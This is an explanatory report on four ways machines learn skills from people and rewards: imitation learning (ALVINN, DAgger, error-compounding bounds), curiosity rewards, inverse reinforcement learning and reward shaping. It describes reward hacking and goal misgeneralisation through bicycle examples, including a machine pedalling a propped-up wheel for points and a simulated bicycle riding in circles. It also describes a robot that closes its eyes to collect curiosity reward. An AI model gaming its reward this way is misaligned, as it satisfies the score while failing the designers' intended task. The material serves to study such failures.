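# Imitation, curiosity, goal inference and reward shaping: four ways machines acquire human-like skills, and how each can go wrong

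## Why machines learn skills from people and rewards

Imitation learning, curiosity-driven exploration, inverse reinforcement learning and reward shaping are four ways to give a machine a skill that people cannot write down as a program. Most adults can ride a bicycle, for example, but hardly any of them could tell an engineer how they do it. All four methods belong to machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which software improves through training on data or through its own experience. A system trained in any of these ways can become good at something other than what its designers wanted.

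The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the bicycle a standard example of unspoken knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he could ride without being able to tell how he kept his balance, and that a rider whose idea of balance is entirely wrong can still cycle happily. In *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, Wertheim (2007) explains that novices learn to steer toward the side on which they are falling, and that the resulting curve turns the toppling force into the force that holds the bicycle on the curve. For a steady turn at speed $v$ and lean angle $\theta$, the radius is $v^2/(g\tan\theta)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres. But the formula describes a turn that is already in balance, and it leaves out how soon and how hard to move the handlebars to get there. ACM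 Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How* describes an expert rider, Destin, who needed eight months of daily practice to ride a bicycle with reversed steering, even though the rule was simple.

People who cannot state the rules for a task can often give examples of it or judge the results. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich distinguish two kinds of task. People perform the first kind easily and can give examples, but cannot explain how they do it. They perform the second kind badly or not at all, but can still judge how well it is done, as with running a national power grid efficiently. Cycling allows both approaches, since a rider can demonstrate it and any bystander can see whether the machine fell over.

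### Four ways to teach a machine to ride

The most direct method is to copy a rider. Engineers fit a bicycle with sensors that record, many times a second, its speed, its lean and how the rider moves the handlebars. This recording, called a demonstration, pairs each situation with the rider's action. A neural network trains on the pairs until it can predict the rider's action in each recorded situation, and then the engineers let it steer. This method, called behaviour cloning, needs no score and no theory of balance. But the network learns only about situations the rider got into, so it gets few examples of how to recover from a bad wobble if the rider is good.

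A machine can also start learning to ride a bicycle with no rider to copy and no destination. In one version of curiosity-driven exploration, a second network predicts what the bicycle will do next, and the learner gets points whenever the prediction is wrong. At first almost everything is surprising, including falling over. Once the second network predicts falls well, falling brings few points. The hope is that the remaining surprises lie further down the road, where only a machine that stays upright can reach them, but the machine might instead keep finding new ways to crash. In their standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call this kind of score an intrinsic reward, as opposed to an extrinsic reward, which comes from outside the learner and scores the task itself.

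Like copying, inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations, but it aims to recover the rider's goal. Suppose a rider swings wide around wet leaves and slows before every junction. A program searches for a scoring rule that would make this a sensible way to collect points, such as a large penalty for falling and a small one for delay. Engineers then train a machine to score well under that rule, perhaps on streets the rider never visited. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021), Christian describes the method as working backwards from behaviour to the points that the behaviour is presumably maximising. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's actions follow from their goals. For example, a rider who brakes late may enjoy the risk or may have noticed the junction late. Even if the rider pursued the goal perfectly,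 many rules would fit the same riding. Sutton and Barto give the extreme case of a rule that awards the same points everywhere, which makes every way of riding optimal.

Reward shaping means giving a machine extra rewards for progress towards a goal. A machine rewarded only for reaching the end of a street may never get there, so its designers add smaller rewards along the way, such as for each second it stays upright or each metre it moves closer to the end. Good shaping rewards make learning much faster, but bad ones can lead the machine to collect rewards instead of doing the task. In 1998, for example, a simulated bicycle learned to collect its progress rewards by riding in circles.

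Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* covers these methods in successive chapters titled "Shaping", "Curiosity", "Imitation" and "Inference". The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, which announced the book in *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020), describes it as a chronicle of technical work on AI safety.

### The Markov decision process

Researchers describe all four methods with the same mathematical framework, the Markov decision process (MDP). It divides the world into an agent, which makes choices, and an environment, which is everything else. Sutton and Barto treat a robot's motors, its sensors and whatever computes its reward as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will.

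| Term | Meaning | For the bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| State | The situation at one moment | Speed, lean, rate of lean, handlebar angle, position |
| Action | What the agent does next | A push on the handlebars, a turn of the pedals |
| Policy | The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state | A network that takes in sensor readings and puts out a steering command |
| Reward | A number that scores one step | +1 on arrival, −1 for a fall, 0 otherwise |
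| Discount factor | How much a reward shrinks for each step of delay | 0.99 per step |
| Return | The discounted sum of all rewards on a ride | One number for the whole ride |
| Value | The return to expect from a given state onward | High when upright, low when tipping over |

The Markov condition, named after a Russian mathematician, requires the state to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A bicycle's lean angle alone doesn't meet this condition, because a bicycle leaning 10 degrees and coming upright is less likely to fall than one leaning 10 degrees and going down. Adding how fast the angle is changing, and in which direction, brings the state much closer to meeting it.

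In symbols, *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) gives an MDP as a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma\rangle$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. At time step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t|s_t)$, where $\pi$ is its policy. The environment moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$ and issues a reward $r_t = R(s_t,a_t)$. The return of a whole ride $\tau$, and the expected return of a policy, are then, in the notation of *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022),

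$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t, \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[G(\tau)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the rides that the policy might produce. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible $J$. (Some authors count costs in place of rewards, and then a lower $J$ is better.) The value of a state is the same average over rides that begin there:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G \mid s_0=s].$$

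Two states can have the same reward but different values. A bicycle leaning 40 degrees at walking pace has not fallen yet, so it has the same reward at that instant as an upright one, but its value is far lower because it is likely to fall. Values also let a program learn before a ride is over. The return from step $t$ onward is $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, so the program can correct its estimate of one state's value as soon as it has the reward and an estimate of the next state's value.

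The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, is part of telling the machine what to do. When $\gamma$ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the infinite sum stays finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. But the same setting makes distant rewards nearly worthless. If a machine makes ten decisions a second and arrives after 50 seconds, its single point for arrival is worth less than 0.007 when measured from the start. With $\gamma = 1$, which is safe only when rides are sure to end, the point keeps its full value, but a two-hour detour then scores the same as the direct route.

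Reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. Sutton and Barto call this the reward hypothesis. They defend it as flexible and widely useful in practice, which is a weaker claim than saying it is true of people.

### Learning from answers and learning from scores

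Behaviour cloning is a case of supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. Barto and Dietterich state the general problem as follows. The learner receives pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, e.g. a bicycle's state and the rider's response. The inputs come from some fixed probability distribution $D(x)$. The learner looks for a function $h$ that keeps the expected loss small,

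$$\sum_x D(x)\,L(y,h(x)),$$

where the loss $L$ measures how far the prediction $h(x)$ is from the answer $y$. Since nobody can compute this sum exactly, learning algorithms minimise the average loss over the training examples, usually with some penalty on needlessly complicated functions.

The factor $D(x)$ makes errors count heavily in common situations, little in rare ones, and not at all in situations with zero probability. If the rider never leaned past 5 degrees when riding straight, training barely constrains what the network does at 15 degrees. Low error on the training distribution therefore does not guarantee low error under distribution shift, when the situations a system meets in use differ from those in its training data.

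In reinforcement learning, the learner gets scores for its actions but isn't given the right answers. Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal, when the phone shows how good the current spot is but not where to go. The learner's choices also determine what it sees, so its inputs don't come from a fixed distribution $D(x)$. This creates a conflict between exploiting the best action found so far and exploring others. The conflict is unavoidable because the learner has to try a worse action to find out that it is worse. One can always turn a supervised problem into a reinforcement problem by treating small losses as large rewards, but there is no general way to do the reverse.

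Trial and error works tolerably when scores come often, but it can take a very long time with a sparse reward, one that is zero almost everywhere. Suppose a machine that steers at random has an 80% chance of surviving each second of a 60-second ride down a street. It will reach the end about once in 650,000 attempts ($0.8^{60}$). If only arrival earns a point, a ride that fails after 50 seconds scores zero, the same as one that fails after one second, so the score gives the learner no basis for preferring the policy that nearly succeeded.

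The four methods get around this problem in different ways. Cloning uses no reward, while curiosity and shaping add rewards that arrive sooner. Inverse reinforcement learning can help if the rule it recovers from a rider scores the middle of the journey as well as the end. But all four train the machine on something other than getting to the end of the street.

### What designers want and what the system pursues

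This report distinguishes three objectives. The intended objective is what the designers want, such as a machine that carries bread home from the bakery without hurting anyone. The specified objective is what the training signal rewards, whether that is agreement with a rider, surprise, an inferred scoring rule or metres covered. The learned objective is what the trained system pursues once it is running. "Pursues" is partly shorthand for saying that a certain goal predicts the system's behaviour across many situations. There may be no goal that predicts a simple cloned policy's behaviour very well.

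Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind drew a similar distinction in the first post on its safety blog, which Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. MacSurfer's *Google’s DeepMind asks what it means for AI to fail* reports that they distinguish the ideal specification (the wish), the design specification, and the revealed specification (the behaviour). Behaviour is easier to observe than a learned objective but less informative, because two systems with different goals can behave identically as long as their situations stay the same.

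A specified objective can be better for learning than the intended one. Sutton and Barto give the human sense of taste as an example. Evolution selects for surviving offspring, but no animal can observe its own reproductive fitness or the nutritional value of most foods, so animals evolved a liking for certain tastes. A learner with limited senses and time does better with this substitute than it would with the real target. The substitute can also do harm where the food supply is very different from the ancestral one.

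Reward hacking is scoring highly on the specified objective while failing the intended one. Suppose the designers of the bread-carrying machine give it a point for every turn of the rear wheel, assuming that a turning wheel means the bicycle is moving. The machine props the frame against a fence with the wheel off the ground and pedals all afternoon, earning points without going anywhere. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) classed reward hacking among the accidents that come from a wrong objective function, distinct from harm done during learning and from objectives that are right but impractical to check often. The worry is much older than machine learning. Sutton and Barto quote Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, on a magic charm that "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

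Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a machine in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Suppose the designers get the reward right this time, giving one point for reaching the bakery and nothing for anything else. In every training ride, the bakery is at the end of a green cycle lane. When the bakery moves across town, the machine still rides skilfully to the end of the green lane and stops in front of an empty shop. Falling off on an unfamiliar hill would have been an ordinary failure of skill, but here the machine rode well and followed the wrong goal. It had learned to "follow the green lane", which was indistinguishable from "go to the bakery" during training because both led to the same place on every ride.

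We can tell the two failures apart by applying the original reward rule to the bad behaviour. The wheel-spinner still scores highly, so the rule is at fault and needs to be improved. The lane-follower scores zero at the empty shop, so the rule was fine, but the training rides were too much alike and need more variety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) also lists defining a system's purpose separately from checking that the system works as specified. Such a check would miss the wheel-spinner, which does what the rule rewards, and would catch the lane-follower only if the test moved the bakery.

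## Copying human actions, from 1988

In 1988 a neural network steered a van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon University campus. Pomerleau describes the network in *ALVINN* (short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network). It took in a camera image and laser range readings and put out a steering direction. It had trained on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. At this stage it was copying a formula, with no human driver involved.

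The pictures took about six hours to compute, and the network often drove badly on real roads that looked different from them, such as roads with sharper curves. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a person instead. Someone drove the van at about 4 miles per hour while the network trained on each camera image paired with the driver's steering direction. After about five minutes, the network could drive the van by itself.

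This network was tiny, with about 5,000 connections to adjust. Its input was an image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, which gave 960 values. These fed 5 hidden units, which fed 30 outputs running from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained it to produce a smooth hill of activity centred on the driver's direction, rather than to switch on a single output. The target value for an output at distance $d_i$ from that direction was $e^{-d_i^2/10}$. Slightly different views of the road then had slightly different targets, which is easier to learn than a sudden jump from one output to the next. The van steered by the centre of the hill, which could lie between two outputs.

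A good driver stays in the middle of the road and so never demonstrates how to get back from the verge. Pomerleau had already seen this problem in 1988 and addressed it by shifting each image sideways in software, as if the van had been in the wrong place. Seven shifts to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, turned each original image into 15 training examples. Pomerleau also corrected the steering direction for each shifted image, so the examples of recovery came from geometry rather than from the driver.

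A long straight road could also make the network forget how to take curves. To prevent this, it trained on a store of 200 examples, and each new batch of 15 replaced the 10 whose steering it already predicted best and 5 chosen at random. The random replacements gradually removed examples in which the driver had steered wrongly. After about 50 rounds of training, the van could drive at up to its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that the network had not trained on. Separate networks learned to drive on a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Each drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or the van reached a difficult intersection.

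Without being told what to look for, the networks learned to detect painted lines on multi-lane roads and road edges on single-lane roads. They were trained to match the driver's steering, so any feature that predicted the steering was useful, even one that only coincided with the driver's choices. Relying on such a feature is called causal confusion.

### How small mistakes compound

Behaviour cloning, in symbols, looks for the policy

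$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy and $d_{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of states that the expert visits. The policy class $\Pi$ contains all the policies the learner could end up with, and $\ell$ measures disagreement with the expert. But once the learner takes over, its own actions determine which states come next. Its steering therefore causes a distribution shift even if the weather and the road stay the same.

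Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. They count costs, not rewards, and each of the $T$ steps costs between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert on an average fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon.$$

A short argument gives the same formula. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, it follows a sequence of states that the expert could have produced, so the chance that it ever disagrees is at most $T\varepsilon$. After that, the demonstrations may be no guide to what to do, and the learner can go wrong on at most $T$ steps. Multiplying the two bounds gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

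For example, suppose a cloned bicycle-riding policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, and its first mistake puts it in a ditch for the rest of the ride. The expected number of lost steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-0.99^t),$$

which is about 37 for a ride of 100 steps and about 114 for a ride of 200. If the machine could recover from each mistake at once, it would lose only 1 step and 2 steps. Doubling the length of the ride roughly triples the loss here, and the increase is even closer to fourfold when mistakes are rare. At an error rate of 0.1%, the losses are about 4.9 and 18.8 steps. (At 1%, the bound allows a loss of 100 steps out of 100 and 400 out of 200, so it's useless as a forecast. Its value is in showing how fast the loss can grow.)

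### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

The obvious remedy is to get the expert's advice on the states that the learner actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains a policy on the recorded states and actions.
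2. The new policy does the task, and a program records the states it gets into.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
4. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the designers keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2, with a probability that shrinks each round. This keeps the poor early policies from filling the collection with situations a better policy would never reach.

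If a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the policy itself visits, Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon.$$

The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, quiet road the expert would be back on course within a few steps, so $u$ is small. With $u=5$ and a 1% error rate, a 200-step ride loses at most 10, compared with 114 in the ditch example. On a cliff path even an expert can't undo a fall, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, which brings back the quadratic bound.

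The two bounds also measure $\varepsilon$ on different states. A policy's $\varepsilon$ can be higher under DAgger because the expert may be harder to copy during wobbles and near-crashes than on smooth rides. The guarantee for the whole algorithm depends on how well the best single policy in the class could have done on all the states that came up, and it requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

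Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a bad turn can send the kart over the edge. A simple linear controller learned to steer from images of 25 by 19 pixels, using steering examples from a human expert. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Plain cloning didn't improve with more laps, mostly because the expert's laps were so similar. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier method of theirs, which picked at random among several policies as it drove, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

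In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. It jumped over obstacles from well back, so its demonstrations never showed Mario standing right up against one, and the cloned policy often got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert's choice of action in that position was then added to the training data. They eventually averaged about 3,000 units of distance on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The best average, 3,030, came from letting the expert take some of the actions, with its share halving each round. Without this help the average was 2,980, possibly because the early rounds produced many near-identical examples of Mario being stuck.

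DAgger made less difference in a test on handwritten words, where it raised the share of correctly read letters from 83.6% to 85.5%. The learner's previous guess was only a small part of the input for the next letter, so one mistake had little effect on the next guess. Mistakes compound much more when an action changes most of what the learner sees next, as in driving.

DAgger gives the expert the hard job of judging situations that the learned policy got into. It also requires letting a half-trained policy act, which is fine in a video game but dangerous on a public road. So it matters whether the quadratic penalty of plain cloning is unavoidable.

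### When demonstrations alone are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that under certain conditions it is avoidable. Their result concerns cloning with the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Adding up logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a product:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=-\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

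The product is the probability that the policy would choose all of the expert's actions in a demonstration. So although training proceeds step by step, it fits the distribution of whole rides. If the policy class contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(\mathbb{P}^{\hat\pi},\mathbb{P}^{\pi^*})\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the probability distribution of the learner's rides differs from that of the expert's. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The formula doesn't include the ride's length, $T$. If the score for a whole ride lies between 0 and 1, the learner's expected score is at most $D_H$ below the expert's, however long the ride is. If the learner can lose up to 1 point at every step, the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, not $T^2$.

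This is easiest to see when every policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. A policy that departs from the expert at some point on a fraction $p$ of rides agrees with all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, we can be 99% confident that every policy that fits all the demonstrations departs from the expert on fewer than 2% of rides. At least one candidate fits them all, because the expert's policy is among the candidates. The calculation counts whole rides, so the result is the same whether a ride has 100 steps or 10,000.

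Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds. In the ditch example, the error rate stayed at 1% per step as the ride got longer, so 87% of 200-step rides ended in the ditch. Under the new conditions, the error rate can't stay fixed, because longer demonstrations also contain more information. If at most 2% of rides contain any departure, the error rate per step has to fall as the rides get longer, which cancels one of the two factors of $T$.

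The size of the policy class also mustn't grow much with $T$. A single network that controls every step meets this condition, but a separate network for each step doesn't. The learner must also be able to match the expert's actions exactly, or at least their probabilities. This is realistic when the expert chooses among four buttons, but less so when the expert sets a handlebar angle, which can take infinitely many values.

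### Continuous actions

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with a simple learning problem. The learner has to recover a gently varying function on the interval from 0 to 1, given its exact value at $n$ random points. It can get within about $1/n$ of the right answer, but in the worst case it will almost never match it exactly. A learner that steered this way would be slightly off from the first step of every ride, so counting the rides without a departure doesn't help, and the outcome depends on whether small departures shrink or grow.

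Simchowitz and colleagues prove that an imitator's errors can grow rapidly even if the machine is stable, i.e. if it settles down quickly after a disturbance. In the problems they construct, the machine is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, and the expert is deterministic and smooth (a small change in the situation changes the action only a little). Any imitator that is also smooth and deterministic can still have an error in use that is exponentially larger than the best achievable error on the expert's data. Over $T$ steps, the error grows at least as fast as $1.05^T$, which is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200, until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the imitator is.

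The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from the demonstrations which machine it has. The control that steadies one machine destabilises the other. Both machines settle down by themselves, so leaving the controls alone would be safe, but it would copy either expert poorly. A smooth policy that copies the demonstrations well must destabilise one of the machines, so that small errors grow. If the learner knew how its machine responds to the controls, it could rule out the dangerous policies. No method can learn this from the demonstrations alone, so the result also covers methods that infer the expert's goal without interacting with the machine.

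In a simulation of such a system, cloning with a squared-error loss produced errors that compounded badly. Leaving the controls at zero gave larger errors at first, but these didn't build up, and it eventually beat every learned policy.

More complicated policies can get around the result, such as those that carry out several actions before looking again (action chunking) or choose actions with a randomness that varies from state to state. Both kinds did better than plain cloning in the simulation. Even plain cloning works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. Pomerleau's shifted images gave ALVINN some of this spread artificially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the machine is unstable when left alone, as a bicycle is at walking pace, no type of policy or training method can avoid exponential growth in error in general, although well-spread demonstrations still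 help.

### When the learner cannot represent the expert

Foster and colleagues also assume that the expert's policy is in the class of policies the learner can choose from. When it isn't, the class is called misspecified. This is common, because experts often have information that the learner lacks. The Mario planner, for example, could read the game's internal state, while the learner had only features of the screen and its own recent actions.

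Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, prove that misspecification brings the dependence on length back. Even if some policy in the class is very close to the expert, cloning with the log loss can choose another whose squared Hellinger distance from the expert is about $T$ times larger. (Language models train on the same objective when they learn to predict text word by word.)

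A made-up example shows how this can happen. Policy A copies the expert perfectly on 999 rides out of 1,000 and gets every step wrong on the remaining one. Policy B has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a mistake at every step of every ride. A is wrong on 0.1% of steps and B on 0.05%, so if all mistakes count equally, B will have the lower loss in training that adds it up step by step. But if each ride has 1,000 steps, B makes at least one mistake on 39% of rides and A on 0.1%.

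Rohatgi and colleagues show that every step-by-step objective of this kind, including those that online methods such as DAgger use, has the same weakness in the worst case. The demonstrations contain enough information for an estimator to avoid this weakness by comparing policies over whole rides, but the computation is impractical. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can fully remove the dependence on $T$, even for a fairly simple class of models.

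Some experimental evidence suggests that misspecification matters in practice. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts to control a simulated walker, dog and humanoid with full knowledge of the simulator's state. The imitators received only the last three observations. The researchers varied the episode length from 50 to 450 steps and rescaled the rewards so that longer episodes wouldn't automatically produce larger losses. Cloning's shortfall still rose strongly with length, while DAgger's rose less, probably because its policies can recover from mistakes. Foster and colleagues had found that length had little effect in similar tasks when the policy class did contain the expert. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental cause than having too few demonstrations.

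I would treat this as suggestive.

The comparison draws on two separate papers. The imitators in Song and colleagues' paper also had continuous actions and a squared-error loss, so the mechanism that Simchowitz and colleagues describe may have contributed.

All of these results can be true together because they rest on different assumptions:

| Assumptions | How the gap from the expert can grow with length $T$ | Source |
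|---|---|---|
| Error rate $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states | Extra cost up to $T^2\varepsilon$ | Ross and Bagnell |
| Error rate $\varepsilon$ on the learner's own states | Extra cost up to $uT\varepsilon$ | Ross and colleagues |
| Log loss; class contains the expert | Extra cost in proportion to $T$; no growth if the total score is capped | Foster and colleagues |
| Log loss; class doesn't contain the expert | Squared Hellinger distance up to about $T$ times the best available, or worse | Rohatgi and colleagues |
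| Continuous actions; smooth, deterministic imitator | Exponential, up to a ceiling | Simchowitz and colleagues |

ALVINN fell outside the favourable case on two counts. Its steering was continuous, and its driver could see far more than 960 pixels.

### Imitators that stop

All the policies described so far have to choose an action in every state, even one that looks nothing like the demonstrations. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies policies that can instead stop or hand control back to the expert. The learner has full demonstrations from a training environment, but from a new environment it has only recordings of the states an expert passed through, without the actions. Dashcam footage from another city, for example, shows where drivers went but not how they turned the wheel.

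For deterministic policies, their algorithm, SeqRejectron, first finds the policies in the class that agree with every demonstration. It picks one to act and a small set of others, called validators, to check it. The acting policy stops when a validator would act differently. The expert's policy is among the candidates if the class contains it, but the algorithm can't identify it. So it uses the recordings from the new environment to choose validators that will usually disagree with the acting policy at least as early as any given candidate would. If the designers tolerate late stops on 5% of the recordings, sets of 20 validators are enough, whatever the length of the task. The algorithm combines several such sets for extra confidence.

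Goel and colleagues prove that the policy will rarely stop in the training environment and that, before it stops in the new one, it will do little worse than the expert. With $n$ demonstrations and $n$ recordings, the frequency of stopping in training and the gap from the expert, measured as a fraction of the largest possible cost, both shrink roughly as $\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$.

They tested a simplified version with three validators in five simulated environments, where the expert took over whenever the policy stopped. In a pendulum task with a 40% heavier pendulum, the method closed 99.8% of the gap between the expert and a clone that never stops. It closed 98%, 89% and 61% of the gap in three Atari games in harder modes, and 51% for a two-legged walker with much weaker motors. A policy that handed over at the start would close the whole gap, so these figures are informative only because the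 policies stopped in just 1.6% to 6.2% of episodes in the training environment. Simpler stopping rules did about as well in every task except the pendulum.

The method also failed when the walker was in trouble but its states looked familiar. After a single shove at the start of an episode, its later states resembled those in training, and stopping recovered none of the gap. Goel and colleagues point out that recordings of an expert in the new environment may not exist before a system goes into use. They give no general limit on how often the policy will stop in a new environment, and a large change can make it stop in nearly every episode. Their analysis of handovers assumes an expert who can take over at any moment without penalty.

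## Rewarding surprise and novelty, from 1991

A learner with no expert to copy has to discover for itself what its actions do. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two ways to reward it for doing so. One of them, described in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991), uses a controller that chooses the actions and a world model that predicts the next sensor readings. The controller is rewarded when the model's predictions are wrong, as in the example of the curious bicycle. As the model improves, the reward shrinks and the controller moves on to something else, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

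This works only where practice improves the model. One common measure of surprise is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what then happened. The result is in bits. Suppose a machine can either flip a fair coin or look around the corner of a corridor. At first its model gives equal probability to eight possible views around the corner, and it learns the right one over four visits:

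| Visit | Probability given to the right view | Surprise: corridor | Surprise: coin | Improvement: corridor | Improvement: coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 3.00 bits | 1 bit | – | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 bits | 0 bits |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.14 | 0 |

The corridor's surprise falls to zero, but the coin yields one bit on every flip. With a discount factor of 0.99, endless flipping has a total discounted reward of 100 bits, compared with about 4 for the corridor. In a large maze, the machine might still explore for a long time, since each new corner yields 3 bits. But once the unexplored corners are too far away, flipping the coin yields more reward. A television that jumps to one of 1,000 channels at random would yield about 10 bits per press of the remote. Researchers call this attraction to randomness the noisy-TV problem.

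Schmidhuber described the flaw in a second paper from the same year and proposed a remedy. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), the reward is for improvement in prediction, which is zero for the coin. A further network, $C$, estimates how large the model's error will be in a given situation. After each step, $C$ trains on the error that has just occurred, and the reward is the resulting fall in its estimate for that same situation:

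$$r_t = C_{\text{before}}(s_t,a_t)-C_{\text{after}}(s_t,a_t).$$

The reward is negative if the model's estimated error rises. Schmidhuber tested this reward in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions to the learner's actions were random and others followed fixed rules. The model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the learner concentrated on states where the model could still improve.

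### Robots that look for learning progress

A robot's sensors almost never give exactly the same readings twice, so it is hard to tell whether its predictions are improving for "the same situation". *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) showed how a careless measure of improvement goes wrong. Suppose a robot in front of a television showing static gets a reward whenever its prediction error is lower than it was a moment ago. The robot can open and close its eyes repeatedly, collecting a reward each time it closes them because the picture becomes perfectly predictable, although it has learned nothing.

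Their remedy was to compare errors only among similar situations. The robot starts with a single region that contains every combination of sensor readings and actions. When a region has collected enough examples, a program splits it in two so that the outcomes within each half are as alike as possible. Each region $R$ keeps its own list of prediction errors, and its learning progress is

$$LP_R(t)=\bar e_R(t-\tau)-\bar e_R(t),$$

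where $\bar e_R$ is the average of recent errors in that region. Closing the eyes now brings no reward, because the program compares the error with the last time the eyes were closed. In Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner's *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007), the average typically covered about 25 errors and the gap $\tau$ was 15. The robot usually chose the action whose region had recently shown the most progress, and sometimes acted at random.

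They first tried this on a simulated robot that could drive around and make sounds. It had to predict its distance from a toy. Sounds in one range of frequencies made the toy move at random, sounds in another made it jump to the robot, and sounds in a third made it stop. After about 250 random actions, the robot mostly made the sounds that brought the toy to it, because the distance was then easy to predict. It then switched to the sounds that stopped the toy, which made prediction harder because the distance depended on how the robot drove. It rarely made the sounds with random effects. Across 100 runs, it learned to predict its distance from the stopped toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

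The next robot was real: Sony's robot dog AIBO, on a baby's play mat with one toy to bite and another to hit. It could turn its head, bite and swing a leg, and its sensors registered whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. In a typical run it first looked around, then bit and swung in all directions, and only later aimed each action at the right toy. A run on the physical robot took most of a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues built a simulation from several thousand recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot went through a period of repeatedly biting the right toy in every run, and a period of repeatedly hitting the right toy in 78% of runs.

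Nobody had rewarded the robot for either. But its designers had supplied the biting and hitting movements, and the toys came to rest after every action. The robot had to learn where to aim, which is much easier than learning to control its legs and jaws from scratch.

### Counting visits

A simpler reward for novelty needs no predictions. The program counts how often the learner has visited each state, and pays less each time. If $n(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, two common formulas are

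$$r=\frac{1}{n(s)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}.$$

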